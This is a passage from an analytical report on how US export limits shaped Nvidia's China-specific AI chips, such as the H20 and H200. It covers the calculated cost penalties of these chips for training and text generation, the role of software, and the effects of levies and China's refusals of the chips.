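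| RTX 4090D (RTX 4090) | 2023 TPP limit for gaming chips | Cores, by 11% | 1.12 on one card, calculated | About 1.0 on one card, calculated | From December 2023; number unknown |
| H20 (H100; B200) | 2023 TPP limit for data-centre chips | Arithmetic, by 85% | 3.8; 7.0, calculated | 0.5; 0.9, calculated | About 1.4 million by April 2025, calculated |
| RTX Pro 6000D (B200) | Reported 2025 limit on memory bandwidth | Memory speed and cores | Unknown | 2.1, calculated | From September 2025; number unknown |
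| B30A (B300) | None | Half of the chip | 1.24, calculated | 1.24, calculated | Samples only |
| H200 (B300) | 2026 limits set to allow it | None | 1.45, calculated | 1 to 5, calculated | About 83,000 sold in the quarter to October 2026, calculated |

None of the penalties in the table was measured directly, which would require running the same job on both chips and knowing what each buyer paid. The A800's training penalty comes closest, because Wang and colleagues timed how long A800s waited for data, but the A100's time was calculated.

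After October 2023, the training penalty against the H100 rose from less than 1.2 on the H800 to 3.8 on the H20, while the penalty for text generation fell from 1.0 to 0.5. Training was far cheaper on the H200 than on the H20, but text generation was not cheaper when memory speed was the only bottleneck.

### Which cuts cost buyers little

The penalty stayed small when Nvidia could meet a limit by cutting a feature that buyers hardly needed, such as the A800's link speed. It also stayed small when the limit did not restrict the feature that mattered most for the task, such as the H20's memory bandwidth for generating text.

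The extra cost from a cut also depends on the rest of the chip and on the model. The slow link that added about 3% to the cost of training on the A800 could add as much as 17% on the faster H800. According to StepFun's figures, the H20's fast memory did not make up for its slow arithmetic when the chip ran DeepSeek-V3.

The RTX 4090D is an exception. Nvidia cut the feature that the rule measured, but the penalty was small because the limit for gaming chips was just below the original card's performance.

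### When software narrows the gap and when it widens it

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues, with DeepSeek as its main example, that chips are no longer the chokepoint US policy assumes, because developers can also improve AI through better algorithms and model designs. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) also describes Chinese developers adapting to the controls with efficient models and better software, but finds that the controls made AI development more expensive and less certain.

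Most such savings don't reduce the penalty, because a competitor with B300s would gain just as much from them. They still help Chinese developers build good models, as Chatham House says.

Software narrows the gap when it relieves a bottleneck that only the restricted chip has. For example, the attention software in *FlashMLA-ETAP* removes redundant calculations, which should help an H20 more than an H100 because the H100 has far more arithmetic capacity to spare.

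Software can also widen the gap, as it would for the H200 if developers outside China learned to train large models entirely in FP4.

### Levies, refusals and shortages

Some of the largest changes in the penalty had nothing to do with a chip's specifications. Rumours of a ban raised the A800's training penalty by more than its slower link did. China's refusal of the H20 more than doubled the text-generation penalty for companies that had to buy Huawei's chips instead.

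The US government's levies mattered much less. Even if buyers had borne the whole 15% payment on the H20, their cost of generating text would have risen by less than 10%. Nvidia could not charge its customers for the 25% duty on the H200.

Design and policy were still partly connected, because China's antitrust regulator objected to the chips Nvidia had weakened to satisfy Washington. But Beijing also kept out most H200s, which Nvidia had not weakened, so reduced performance was probably not its main reason for refusing Nvidia's chips.
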